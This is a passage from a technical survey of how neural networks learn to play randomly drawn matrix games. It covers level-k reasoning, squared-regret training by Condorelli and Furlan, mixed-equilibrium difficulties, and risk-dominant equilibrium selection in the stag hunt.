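However, the adjustment probably explains only part of the change. The other nine networks chose their own dominant actions about 91% of the time on average, only slightly less than the 93% in the uniform population. Replying to a dominant action was therefore still right in at least nine games out of ten, but the large network did so in fewer than eight. A two-point fall in the opponents' reliability is too small to justify a five-point fall in correct replies. Less predictable opponents may also have slowed the large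 network's learning. Spiliopoulos did not measure its regret against the opponents it actually met, which would show how much of the change was a mistake.

Weaker opponents also lowered the large network's payoff. In games with one pure equilibrium, it averaged 0.25 in the mixed population, while networks of the same design averaged 0.33 when playing one another. In most of these games the players' interests are not completely opposed, so one player's mistake can hurt both.

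Spiliopoulos then ranked the ten networks by size and estimated how payoffs depended on the ranks of the two players. In games with one pure equilibrium, moving up one rank raised a network's payoff by about 0.008, but its opponent's rank made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the large network's lower earnings against weaker opponents. A likely reason is that the networks could not recognise their opponents, so even when two strong networks met, each used the rule it had learned for the whole mixture. Spiliopoulos concludes that a sophisticated player should prefer opponents only slightly weaker than itself, but in these games the estimated effect of the opponent's rank is too close to zero to support that advice.

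### From level 1 to level 4

Spiliopoulos also compared the networks' choices with simple rules and continued the series beyond level 2. Level 3 is the best reply to a level-2 opponent, and level 4 is the best reply to a level-3 opponent. In the example game, the row player's choices at levels 1 to 4 are T, M, M and D, so a level-4 player chooses the equilibrium action.

Across all 3×3 games, level 2 predicted 73% of the choices in the uniform population, level 3 70%, level 4 68% and level 1 58%. In games with a single pure equilibrium, level 4 did best with 88%, followed by level 3 with 86% and level 2 with 83%. As in the example, a high level often picks the equilibrium action, so it also predicts the choices of a network that has learned the equilibrium some other way. Level 4's accuracy therefore does not mean that the networks were computing four levels of replies.

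Games without a pure equilibrium give clearer evidence for level 2, because its predictions can't coincide with a pure equilibrium action. In these games, level 2 predicted 56% of choices, and no other rule predicted much more than 40%.

The levels also appeared in order during training. Level 1 described the networks best at first, and its influence peaked after about 40,000 rounds. Level 2 overtook it between 100,000 and 150,000 rounds. In games with one pure equilibrium, level 4 was the most important rule by about round 900,000. Each new stage took longer than the one before. The learning method produces this sequence without any built-in reasoning about opponents. Once many networks behave like level-1 players, the best reply to their moves is usually the level-2 action, so the networks start learning it.

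In the mixed population, level 1 remained the most important rule for the four smallest networks, while level 2 was the most important for the other six. Even a network without hidden layers can follow the level-1 rule. The large networks also went through a level-1 stage early in training, so level-1 play does not prove that a network is small.

### Games with only a mixed equilibrium

Unlike Zizzo and Sgroi's networks, these could express mixed strategies, but they did not learn the equilibrium ones. In 3×3 games with only a mixed equilibrium, the rank correlation between their probabilities and the equilibrium probabilities was 0.39, counting only the actions used in equilibrium. Simple rules, especially level 2, described their choices better than the equilibrium did.

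In 2×2 games, the correlation climbed to about 0.56 within the first 100,000 rounds of training and then fell below 0.2 by the end. In the mixed population, the largest network had a correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.65 for the network with a single layer of five units. Spiliopoulos called the decline during training puzzling. He suspected the cause was that games with only a mixed equilibrium were too rare, but making them as common as the other types did not help. With only two networks in the population, the final correlation was still just 0.31.

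In the later paper, Spiliopoulos notes that these games give no consistent learning signal. If the opponent plays its equilibrium mix, all the actions in a player's own mix have the same expected payoff, so the player has no reason to prefer the equilibrium probabilities. That explains why the networks did not settle on the equilibrium, but not why they moved away from it as they learned.

The learning rule may explain this, because it takes account of which action would have been best but not of how much better it was. Suppose the row player gets 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise, and the column player gets 1 whenever the choices differ. In equilibrium, the column player chooses A only a quarter of the time, because matching on A is worth more to the row player than matching on B. The row player chooses A half the time.

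Under the learning rule, the correct action for the row player is whatever the column player just chose, and the correct action for the column player is the opposite of what the row player just chose. A network minimizes its average squared error by choosing each action with the probability that it will be correct. So the row player copies the column player's probabilities, and the column player reverses the row player's. These adjustments balance only when both players choose A half the time.

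The row player then earns 1 on average, although always choosing A would earn 1.5. Its normalised regret is about 0.17, but the rule does not push it towards A. By the same argument, the balance is at one half in every 2×2 game with only a mixed equilibrium, whatever the payoffs.

This fits the results, in which the trained networks' probabilities gathered around one half and hardly changed as the equilibrium probability varied between 0.2 and 0.8. It also explains why more training and larger networks made the match worse, since both would bring a network closer to what the rule rewards. It does not explain why the match was so good early on.

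If this explanation is right, a longer run would not have helped in these games, though it would probably have improved play in 3×3 games with a pure equilibrium. Spiliopoulos deliberately left the size of payoff differences out of the learning rule, because including it would have meant assuming an attitude to risk. Condorelli and Furlan's squared regret includes it, so their row player would still have a reason to move towards A.

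## Two deep networks trained on a billion games

Spiliopoulos's networks learned which action would have been best, but not how much better it would have been. The economists Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan kept his basic set-up but trained two networks on the size of their mistakes. They released their paper in September 2024 as *Deep Learning to Play Games* and revised it in May 2025 as *Deep Learning Across Games*.

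### A stream of new games

One network always plays as the row player and the other as the column player. Each receives both players' payoffs as input. In the revised version, each network has eight hidden layers of 512 units.

Adding 10 to all of a player's payoffs, or doubling them, doesn't change the player's best replies. Condorelli and Furlan therefore shift each player's payoffs so that they average zero and scale them to a fixed overall size. They draw each player's table separately, with equal probability, from all the tables that meet these two conditions. In the example game, the same shift and scaling change the row player's payoffs for T from 5, 9 and 3 to 0.24, 1.67 and −0.48.

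Each round of training has five steps:

1. The program draws a batch of 128 new games.
2. Each network reads the games and gives a mixed strategy for each one.
3. The program works out what every action would have earned on average against the opponent's mixed strategy, and from this each player's regret.
4. It squares the regrets, averages them over the batch and adjusts each network's weights to lower that network's own average. The opponent's strategies count as fixed.
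5. It reduces the learning rate slightly and starts again.

The networks went through about 8.4 million such rounds. In 2×2 games, they learned nearly as well from one game at a time as from batches.

### Why the loss is squared regret

If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the best payoff a player could get does not depend on what the player does. Lowering regret by one point is then the same as raising the payoff by one point, so a network that minimises plain regret is simply maximising its payoff. Squaring the regret changes the size of each step. If the scores that go into the softmax were the only adjustable numbers, one step would be:

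change in an action's score = learning rate × 2 × regret × probability of the action × (payoff of the action − player's average payoff)

A network that maximises its payoff follows the same formula without the factor "2 × regret".

That factor matters most in games whose only equilibrium is mixed. One example is the game from the end of the previous section, in which the row player gets 3 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B, and the column player gets 1 if their choices differ. In equilibrium, the row player chooses A half the time and the column player chooses A a quarter of the time.

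If the column player chooses A 35% of the time, A earns the row player 1.05 and B earns 0.65, so the row player moves towards A. Once the row player chooses A more than half the time, the column player moves away from A. When the column player's share of A drops below a quarter, the row player moves back towards B. Two players who directly maximise their payoffs circle the equilibrium in this way forever. With tiny steps they stay on the same loop, and with larger steps they spiral outwards.

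Squared regret makes each lap smaller than the last. The row player's regret is the payoff difference of 0.40 times the probability of choosing B, so it is 0.24 if the row player chooses A 40% of the time and 0.16 if it chooses A 60% of the time. Payoff maximisation would change the scores equally in both cases. With squared regret, the change is 1.5 times as large at 40%, where the row player is still approaching the equilibrium mix, as at 60%, where it has gone past it. The column player's steps follow the same pattern.

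With small enough steps, the two players spiral in to the equilibrium in any 2×2 game whose only equilibrium is mixed. But this calculation treats a single game in isolation, and a network has to use the same weights for every game.

In the first version, Condorelli and Furlan tested the objective directly by training networks for 2×2 games on plain regret instead of squared regret. They kept the network size, number of games and information the same, and left the rest of the design almost unchanged. Average regret was still close to zero in games with one pure equilibrium, but in games with only a mixed equilibrium it was 0.97, compared with 0.019 for networks trained on squared regret. The failure therefore came from the objective, though they had done little to tune the alternative, and a better learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

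Training also gives the networks the opponent's whole mixed strategy, which real players rarely see. In the revised version, Condorelli and Furlan replaced it with a single move drawn at random, the same feedback Spiliopoulos's networks received. The maximum normalised regret in 2×2 games with only a mixed equilibrium then rose from 0.007 to 0.06. With plain regret as the loss, it was 0.18, worse than random play, and the networks never converged. They still learned to play pure equilibria under both losses.

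The rise to 0.06 comes mainly from squaring the losses, not from noise. When a player sees only single moves, squaring gives too much weight to the largest losses, so the equilibrium no longer minimises the loss. In the game above, the row player loses 3 by choosing B against A, which becomes 9 when squared, but loses only 1 by choosing A against B, which stays 1. The two players' adjustments now balance when the row player chooses A 75% of the time, instead of the equilibrium 50%. More training would only bring the networks closer to this wrong answer. Condorelli and Furlan suggest that a different loss, such as one that penalises pure strategies, may solve the problem.

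### How close they came to equilibrium

Condorelli and Furlan tested the trained networks on 131,072 new games of each size. The table shows the average maximum normalised regret in the revised version.

| Size of game | All games | Random play | Games with only a mixed equilibrium | Share of games with only a mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.001 | 0.259 | 0.007 | 13% |
| 3×3 | 0.012 | 0.213 | 0.034 | 21% |
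| 4×4 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 26% |
| 5×5 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 28% |

In 2×2 games, the networks' regret was less than 0.5% of the regret of random play. This figure rose to about 6% in 3×3 games, 11% in 4×4 games and 18% in 5×5 games. The networks for 4×4 and 5×5 games had about 16 times as many weights as the others and trained on four times as many games, but this did not make up for the added difficulty. Condorelli and Furlan expect the problem to become intractable quickly if the network and the amount of training stay the same.

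The first version contains more detail about the errors, but it measures regret in the standardised payoffs, while the revised version uses normalised regret. At (T, L) in the example game, the row player's regret is 1.43 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. The ratio differs from game to game, so an average can't be converted exactly. Random play in 3×3 games has an average regret of 0.68 in the first version and 0.213 in the revised one.

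An agent that plays 3×3 games well on average can still play about one in a hundred badly. In the first version, regret in these games was below 0.15 in 95% of cases, but in the worst 1% it was about 0.37 or more, over half the average for random play. In 2×2 games, the threshold for the worst 1% was only 0.041.

Condorelli and Furlan also measured how far the networks' probabilities were from those of the nearest equilibrium. In 98% of 2×2 games but only 85% of 3×3 games, no probability was off by more than 10 percentage points.

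The networks made more errors when the reasoning took more steps. In 3×3 games that can be solved by repeatedly deleting dominated actions, they put 0.5% of their probability on dominated actions and 1.9% on the larger set of actions deleted at any stage. The second figure is still small, and level-1 or level-2 players would do much worse because they stop reasoning after one or two steps.

### What more training or larger networks would change

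Training in the first version had three phases. The networks learned almost nothing for the first 140 rounds in 2×2 games and the first 220 in 3×3 games. Regret then fell steeply, within a few hundred rounds at most, to about 0.11 in 2×2 games and 0.13 in 3×3 games. For the remaining millions of rounds, it followed a *power law*: each time the amount of training doubled, regret fell by the same percentage.

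According to the published exponents, halving the regret takes about 6 times as much training in 2×2 games and about 23 times as much in 3×3 games. Condorelli and Furlan estimated that the 3×3 networks would need hundreds of billions of further rounds to play as well as the 2×2 networks.

The steep fall in regret came only from games with a pure equilibrium. In games with only a mixed equilibrium, regret followed the slow power law from the start. If training were stopped early, the networks would play most pure equilibria well but seem unable to learn mixed ones.

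In 2×2 games, halving or doubling the number of units in each layer left the average regret almost unchanged, as did pairing two networks of different sizes. However, the errors in these games were already tiny and the results are rounded to two decimals, so a small effect of size would not show.

Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how network size affects regret in 3×3 games. The networks in the first version had 33.6 million weights, trained on two billion games, and ended with about 4% of the regret of random play. Those in the revised version had 1.85 million weights, trained on one billion games, and ended with about 6%. With 18 times the weights and twice the games, the larger networks had only about a quarter less regret. This is weak evidence because the learning rates may also have differed, but it does not suggest that most of the remaining error comes from having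 too few units.

### Why mixed equilibria are harder

A player can find a pure equilibrium by checking which payoffs are larger. A mixed equilibrium also depends on how much larger they are, so small errors matter more. If the column player in the game above chooses A 26% of the time instead of 25%, the row player's best reply changes from a coin toss to always choosing A. Condorelli and Furlan call this instability one of the two main reasons for the slow learning. It affects any learner that responds to an opponent who is also still learning.

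The other reason is computational. Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues (2025) note in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* that computer scientists have proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is, in general, *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of problems that are certain to have a solution because a path through a huge set of possibilities must end somewhere, and a PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Nobody knows a method that solves every PPAD problem in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists.

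The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method from 1964, follows such a path along the edges of a geometric shape until it reaches an equilibrium. In some games the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of actions, though such games seem to be rare in practice. Some related questions, such as whether any equilibrium uses a particular action, are NP-complete. Efficient methods exist for two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

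Like the hardness theorem that Zizzo and Sgroi cited, these results cannot explain errors in games as small as 3×3. A simple way to find all the equilibria of a game without ties is to guess which actions each player uses, solve linear equations for the probabilities that make those actions equally good, and check that no other action is better. Both players must use the same number of actions, which leaves 5 guesses in a 2×2 game, 19 in a 3×3 game and 251 in a 5×5 game. A computer can check these almost instantly, but with 20 actions each there are about 138 billion.

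The instability and the slow learning therefore explain the 3×3 results better than the complexity results do. The complexity results are a reason to doubt that the same method will work in very large games, but not a conclusive one, because a network could fail in the hardest games and still do well in nearly all random ones.

### Changing what the network has to find

Two other projects made the task easier in different ways. In *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (2022), Marris, Gemp and colleagues had already trained a network, the "Neural Equilibrium Solver", on random games without labelled answers. It reads the whole payoff table and proposes what all the players should do, so it has no opponent whose strategy changes during training.

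It also mainly looks for a less demanding kind of equilibrium. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player their own action, and no player gains by disobeying. A traffic light works similarly, letting drivers avoid a crash without each tossing a coin. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, players decide whether to obey before they hear the advice. A Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players choose independently.

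Dropping that condition makes the problem tractable. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and standard methods can find one in polynomial time. Marris and colleagues made the target unique by choosing, for example, the equilibrium closest to random play. A formula computes the probability of every combination of actions from their network's outputs. For coarse correlated equilibria, the network outputs one number per action, which represents the pressure to deviate to that action.

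They also built the network so that the names and order of the players and actions do not matter. As a result, training on one 8×8 game is equivalent to training on more than three billion relabelled copies of it. Condorelli and Furlan's networks had to learn this symmetry from examples. In their first version, shuffling the actions still changed the networks' strategies in 3×3 games by about 3 percentage points on average.

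Marris and colleagues measured how much the players could gain in total by deviating from the network's solution. In 8×8 games the total gain was 0.016, compared with 1.00 if all combinations of actions were equally likely. In 64×64 games, for which they trained a separate network, it was 0.029, compared with 0.59. The network could solve a batch of 4,096 games in 0.0025 seconds, while an ordinary solver took about 0.05 seconds for one game.

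The 8×8 network also found coarse correlated equilibria in larger games, up to 64×64, without further training, though not the particular ones it was supposed to select. In 4×4 games it did worse than a uniform distribution. These results don't imply that two independent players could learn Nash equilibria in 64×64 games, because the network coordinates the players. The exception is a two-player game whose payoffs always add up to the same total. If each player there independently follows their own part of an exact coarse correlated equilibrium, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

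Sychrovský and colleagues kept the Nash equilibrium as the target but narrowed the range of games and allowed more computation per game. Their method plays a game against itself many times before giving an answer. Under a standard rule called *regret matching*, a player chooses actions in proportion to how much it regrets not having used them. In general, the average play under this rule approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which may not be a Nash equilibrium. They added a small network that predicts the next regrets, and trained it to make the players' choices as independent as possible.

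They tried this on variations of a 3×3 game that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1964, in which players who keep switching to their best reply cycle through the same moves. The only equilibrium is mixed. The better of their two trained methods came within 0.00001 of it in every test game, while the best untrained method came that close in a quarter of them.

The training games differed in only one payoff, which ranged from 0 to 0.5. When Sychrovský and colleagues tested the method with values between −1 and 0, it no longer converged to the equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan's networks are less precise, but they handle all 3×3 games and answer in a single pass. Extra computation during play can evidently make up for some of a small network's limits, at least within the family of games it was trained on.

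### Games unlike those in training

Condorelli and Furlan also trained networks on a quarter of all 2×2 games and tested them on the other three quarters. Performance depended on which quarter they used for training. In the first version, average regret was 0.01 with one quarter and 0.09 with another, compared with 0.003 after training on all games and 0.66 for random play.

The revised version explains that the choice matters because some restrictions on the payoffs leave out no strategic situation. Suppose the training includes only games in which each player's payoffs against the opponent's first action add up to less than those against the second. A player cannot choose the opponent's action, so adding a constant to all the player's payoffs against one action never changes the player's best reply. Every excluded game therefore has an equivalent in the training set. Networks trained on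 such a quarter of the games could also play the games they had not seen.

Another restriction keeps only the quarter of games in which, for each player, the two payoffs for matching actions add up to at least as much as the two for different actions. This removes every game in which one player always wants to match and the other always wants to differ, the combination a 2×2 game needs to have only a mixed equilibrium. It also removes games in which both players want to differ. Networks trained on this quarter failed to generalise to the other games.

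Spiliopoulos reached a similar conclusion with an earlier neural network model. The model learned strategic behaviour that carried over to new classes of games only after enough exposure to strategically varied ones. The variety of training games may therefore matter more than their number. For example, an agent that has played millions of coordination games may have learned little about games of pure conflict.

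### Networks that see only their own payoffs

When Condorelli and Furlan hid the opponent's payoffs, the networks that learned the level-1 rule were reasoning soundly. A row player who cannot see the column player's payoffs should consider each column equally likely, even if the column player follows the level-1 rule perfectly. Two level-1 players are therefore each making the best reply they can with the information they have. A researcher who sees both players' payoffs can still calculate a large regret for them, such as the 0.5 at (T, L) in the example game.

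Showing the networks the other player's payoffs would reduce this regret, but more weights or more training would not. The same applies to AI agents that negotiate without knowing each other's goals. In real negotiations, however, people's payoffs are often related, so an agent may be able to infer something about the other side's goals from its own. A network trained on related payoffs could learn to make such inferences and do better than level 1.

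### Earlier networks, students' programs and evolved rules

Condorelli and Furlan report that in 3×3 games with one pure equilibrium, their two networks' moves formed the equilibrium 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Spiliopoulos's networks. They suspect that he lacked the computing power to reach a similar rate.

More training probably explains part of the difference, but the two experiments also differed in network size, loss and feedback. In the revised version's tests, networks that saw only single moves still learned pure equilibria. But those tests used 2×2 games, where Spiliopoulos's networks had also reached a single pure equilibrium 96% of the time. The same test in 3×3 games would show whether the feedback contributed to his lower score.

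Two studies without neural networks ended further from equilibrium. In one of them, *How to play (3×3)-games* (2003), Reinhard Selten, whose learning principle Spiliopoulos had used, and three colleagues had groups of students write programs that could recommend an action in any 3×3 game. Five times in one semester, the programs competed in random games and the students used the results to improve them. According to Condorelli and Furlan's summary, the final programs chose the pure equilibrium in 98% of games that repeated deletion can solve, but failed to compute the equilibrium in games whose only equilibrium was mixed. When there were several pure equilibria, they favoured the one with the highest total payoff.

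Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé (2021), in *Cold play*, used simulated evolution instead of students. Each agent in a large population had a small computer program that determined how it played any two-player game. The agents never played the same game twice. Programs changed through random mutation, and the more successful ones spread. Condorelli and Furlan report that the average rule that emerged chose the same equilibrium as their networks in 2×2 games, but was not in general a *refinement* of Nash equilibrium, meaning a rule that always picks one of the game's equilibria.

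These results contradict the networks' success less directly than they seem to. Condorelli and Furlan's networks each had one partner, which was improving at the same time. The students' programs and the evolved rules had to do well against many different opponents, some of them weak, so departing from equilibrium may have been the better reply.

The objective may also matter, because a competition rewards payoff, and training to maximise payoff did not settle in Condorelli and Furlan's games with only a mixed equilibrium. The search methods were also weaker, since five revisions or random mutations improve a rule much more crudely than millions of gradient steps. A researcher could separate these explanations by training a population of large networks on squared regret, with partners that change at random. If the networks still came close to equilibrium, the variety of opponents would be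 an unlikely cause of the evolved rules' departures from it.

### The conjecture

Condorelli and Furlan conjecture that, for games with any number of actions, two large enough networks with enough training will come as close to equilibrium as desired in all but a tiny fraction of games. They have not proved this. Existing guarantees for this kind of training require either a bowl-shaped loss and an opponent whose behaviour does not change, or a single fixed game in which the players' interests are exactly opposed, and none of these conditions holds here.

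*Meta Learning in Games (2023)* proves that players can learn new games faster by using what they learned from earlier ones. This does not guarantee that two networks will play an equilibrium of an unfamiliar game at the first attempt.

The conjecture has to allow for some failures. When a small change in the payoffs switches play from one equilibrium to another, a network's output changes smoothly, so it must pass through strategies that are not close to either. A larger network can make the transition steeper, so that it affects fewer games, but no finite network can remove it.

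The evidence for the rest of the conjecture is that regret was still falling along the power law when training ended. A power law would eventually bring average regret arbitrarily close to zero, but a curve that levels off slightly above zero could look the same over the range Condorelli and Furlan observed. In 3×3 games, testing whether regret halves once more would take about 23 times as much training.

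## The stag hunt: which equilibrium networks choose when there are several

Two networks that always reach an equilibrium can still do badly, because many games have more than one. In Condorelli and Furlan's tests, about 13% of the 2×2 games and 21% of the 3×3 games had several equilibria. Sometimes one equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff while another is safer.

### A richer equilibrium and a safer one

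The standard example is the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both players hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. Hunting stag together is *payoff-dominant* because it gives each player more than any other equilibrium does.

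Hunting hare together is the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria in 2×2 games by multiplying the two players' losses from deviating alone, and called the equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominant. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare. If the other player hunts stag with probability p, stag earns 4p on average and hare always earns 3, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 3/4.

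The level-1 rule also picks hare, since stag earns only 2 against a random opponent. But level 1 and risk dominance can favor different actions in other games. Suppose the row and column players get 3 and 1 if both choose A, 2 and 4 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The products are 3 for A and 8 for B, so B is risk-dominant, but a level-1 row player chooses A. To choose B, the row player has to consider how much the column player would lose.

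### What the networks chose

Spiliopoulos recorded how often pairs from his population of ten identical networks reached each kind of pure equilibrium, when the game had one:

| Kind of equilibrium | 2×2 games | 3×3 games with two pure equilibria | 3×3 games with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-dominant and payoff-dominant | 73% | 45% | 36% |
| Risk-dominant only | 67% | 41% | 28% |
| Payoff-dominant only | 8% | 18% | 14% |
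| Neither | 11% | 7% | 9% |

In 2×2 games, networks were only slightly more likely to reach a risk-dominant equilibrium if it was also payoff-dominant. When the risk-dominant and payoff-dominant equilibria differed and a pair of networks reached one of the two, they reached the risk-dominant one 84% of the time in 2×2 games and about 65% of the time in 3×3 games.

This preference hardly depended on network size. In his mixed population, the risk-dominant share in 3×3 games with two pure equilibria was 60% for the network without hidden layers, 62% for the largest network, and between 57% and 67% for the other eight. Each figure also depends on the network's partners, which makes the comparison less clear, but having too few units does not seem to cause the safe choice.

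Condorelli and Furlan's much larger networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium in 99% of 2×2 games with several equilibria. The risk-dominant and payoff-dominant equilibria differ in only about 2% of all random 2×2 games. In those games, the networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium 98% of the time and the payoff-dominant one 1.5% of the time.

In 3×3 games with several equilibria, the revised version reports risk-dominant play in 76% of cases. When the risk-dominant and payoff-dominant equilibria differed, the networks chose the risk-dominant one 65% of the time and the payoff-dominant one 29% of the time. Leaving out the remaining cases, as Spiliopoulos did, raises the risk-dominant share to 69%. More training and larger networks had made the pattern almost exact in 2×2 games but changed it little in 3×3 games.

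Multiplying losses is not enough in a 3×3 game, so Condorelli and Furlan used Harsanyi and Selten's more general *tracing procedure*. Both players begin by replying to a shared initial guess about how each will play. The procedure gradually shifts weight from that guess to the players' actual strategies until they reach an equilibrium. Networks that reach a different equilibrium are not necessarily playing badly. Their average normalised regret in 3×3 games with several pure equilibria was only 0.006, so they were usually very close to some equilibrium.

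### Tests for a consistent rule

Condorelli and Furlan checked whether the networks were choosing between equilibria for arbitrary reasons, such as the order of the rows. They altered the games in ways that should not affect a risk-dominant choice. The table gives the average change in the networks' probabilities, in percentage points. It shows a range where the text and summary table of their paper differ slightly.

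| Change to the game | 2×2 games | 3×3 games |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two players' roles | 0.6–0.8 | 5.4–7.1 |
| Reorder the actions | 0.3–0.5 | 3.9–5.6 |
| Change payoffs but keep all best replies | 2.6–4.8 | 5.8–12.9 |
| Raise the payoffs at the chosen equilibrium | 0.0 | 0.0–0.1 |

The networks for 3×3 games also played almost the same way as those for 2×2 games when each player's third action was dominated, with an average difference of about 4 points. Networks retrained from other random starting weights behaved nearly the same.

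Changing the payoffs without changing the best replies separates risk dominance from payoff dominance. Suppose each hunter gets 2 extra whenever the other hunts hare. A lone stag hunter now gets 2, two hare hunters get 5 each, and two stag hunters still get 4 each. The losses from deviating stay the same, so hare is still risk-dominant, but it is now payoff-dominant too. A rule that always picks the payoff-dominant equilibrium would fail this test, because it would switch from stag to hare even though the best replies are the same.

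Regret does not change either, so the training objective does not favor an equilibrium just because it gives both players higher payoffs.

Consistency can also lower the players' payoffs. When the two products are equal or nearly equal, the networks play close to the mixed equilibrium. In the earlier game where both get 10 for matching, this would earn them only 5 each on average. They could have done better by both choosing the action listed first in the table, but they did not learn to do this.

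### Why learning from a random start leads to hare

The objective explains why the networks ignore the extra payoff from stag, but not why they settle on hare. They probably do so because an untrained network plays almost at random, and against random play hare earns 3 and stag earns 2. The first updates therefore move both players towards hare, and each player's move gives the other more reason to follow. For example, once each hunts stag only 40% of the time, stag earns 1.6, so hare's advantage grows from 1 to 1.4.

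The same process can lead both players to one equilibrium even when they at first move in different directions. In the game with A and B, the row player initially earns 0.5 more from A than from B, while the column player earns 1.5 more from B than from A. With squared regret, the column player's first step is nine times as large as the row player's. Once the column player chooses A less than 40% of the time, B becomes the row player's best reply, and both players end up choosing B.

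In a single 2×2 game with two pure equilibria, very small steps from a coin toss always lead to the risk-dominant one if each player's two possible losses add up to the same total, as they do here (3 + 2 and 1 + 4). The two players' probabilities of choosing A add up to 1 at the start. If B is risk-dominant, any step from a sum of 1 lowers the sum, so it never rises above 1 and play cannot reach A. This doesn't prove the same result for Condorelli and Furlan's networks, because their scaling of payoffs meets the condition only roughly and the networks use the same weights for every game.

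None of the experiments on learning across games tests this explanation directly. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) comes closest, using one fixed stag hunt. Its two players start with random probabilities of choosing stag and follow the slope of their own payoff. With the payoffs above, both move towards hare if both start below 3/4, which happens with probability 9/16. The paper's theorem therefore implies that the chance of reaching stag is at most 7/16. With very small, exact steps, the chance is 1/8, because the two starting probabilities must add up to more than 1.5.

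Tang and colleagues also used proximal policy optimization, a common learning algorithm, to train players on stag hunts in which a lone stag hunter lost between 5 and 100. The players rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the loss grew. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a method that starts at random play and gradually makes the players respond more sharply to payoffs. In a game with 128 mixed equilibria, the method arrived at the least risky one.

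Other starting points, learning rules and attitudes to risk can lead to a different equilibrium. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games* (2023), two simulated populations played a stag hunt, and they reached stag from a wider range of average beliefs when their initial beliefs were more varied. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared two learning rules in a two-stage stag hunt, with 100 runs. Noisy best replies whose noise fades over time led to hare. For the other rule, which is designed to find the outcome that is best for both players, the theory predicts stag. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that sufficiently risk-seeking learners in large populations select an equilibrium that is payoff-dominant in a strong sense.

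### How earlier games change the choice

A network that learns across games also brings habits from other games to a stag hunt. In his 2015 transfer study, Spiliopoulos trained populations of ten networks on 70,000 2×2 games each. Seven populations saw only one class of game:

- stag hunts
- prisoner's dilemmas, where each player has a dominant action but both would gain if neither used it
- zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss
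- games with only a mixed equilibrium
- chicken, where the pure equilibria require different actions
- battle of the sexes, where both want to match but disagree about which action to match on
- no-conflict games, where one outcome is best for both

An eighth population saw an equal mix. Learning then stopped, and each population played 1,000 games from every class and from the mix.

In stag hunts, networks trained on prisoner's dilemmas chose the risk-dominant equilibrium 99% of the time, and those trained on zero-sum games almost always did. Networks with mixed training chose it 73% of the time. Networks trained only on stag hunts generally preferred stag, which seems to contradict the idea that a random start leads to hare.

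The learning rule may explain the difference, because it doesn't depend on how much more one action pays than another. In a stag hunt, the best action is to match the opponent's, so the rule doesn't push randomly playing networks towards hare. Chance could decide which equilibrium they reach, and a second population might have settled on hare. The preference for hare after mixed training probably comes from other games, in which the action with the higher total payoff is more often the best reply. Condorelli and Furlan's squared regret, by contrast, can push networks towards hare even within stag hunts.

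Spiliopoulos also asked what the networks carried over from training to new games. He called transfer *deep* if it depended on a game's strategic structure and *superficial* if it depended on similar-looking payoffs. Networks trained on prisoner's dilemmas reached the equilibrium in 99.8% of new prisoner's dilemmas but in only 0.4% of no-conflict games. Networks trained on no-conflict games reached it in 99.9% of new no-conflict games but in only 0.8% of prisoner's dilemmas. After mixed training, the networks reached the equilibrium in 90% of prisoner's dilemmas and 84% of no-conflict games.

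Scores below 1% are far worse than the 25% that random play would achieve. If the tables always listed the actions in the same order, the networks may have learned little more than which row to choose.

In another test, Spiliopoulos changed the payoffs in small steps, turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, then a no-conflict game, then chicken, and then back into a prisoner's dilemma. Most networks trained on a single class of game hardly changed their choices, though those trained on battle of the sexes changed theirs somewhat. Networks trained on a mix of classes changed theirs the most, but they did so gradually rather than jumping where one class became another, so they still relied partly on superficial similarity.

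Deep transfer did not always lead to higher payoffs. Across the mixed test games, the networks trained only on stag hunts had the highest average payoff, 0.324, and those trained on prisoner's dilemmas had the lowest, −0.179. In a prisoner's dilemma, two networks that keep cooperating as they did in training both earn more than two that have learned the equilibrium. They also have higher regret, because each could earn more by switching to the dominant action. But a cooperator paired with a network trained on prisoner's dilemmas would usually get the worst payoff.

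*Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation* (Sampat, 2026), a student dissertation, provides minor evidence on whether such a habit lasts. Sampat trained two networks on about two million stag hunts, after which they chose stag in 99.5% of test games. She then trained them on about three million random games. The preference for stag soon disappeared, but the networks often switched to mixed play rather than to hare. Their final average normalised regret was 0.14, more than half of what random play gives in Condorelli and Furlan's 2×2 games. The networks had not finished learning, so the experiment is better evidence that the habit fades than of what they would eventually have played.

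### Whether hare counts as bounded rationality

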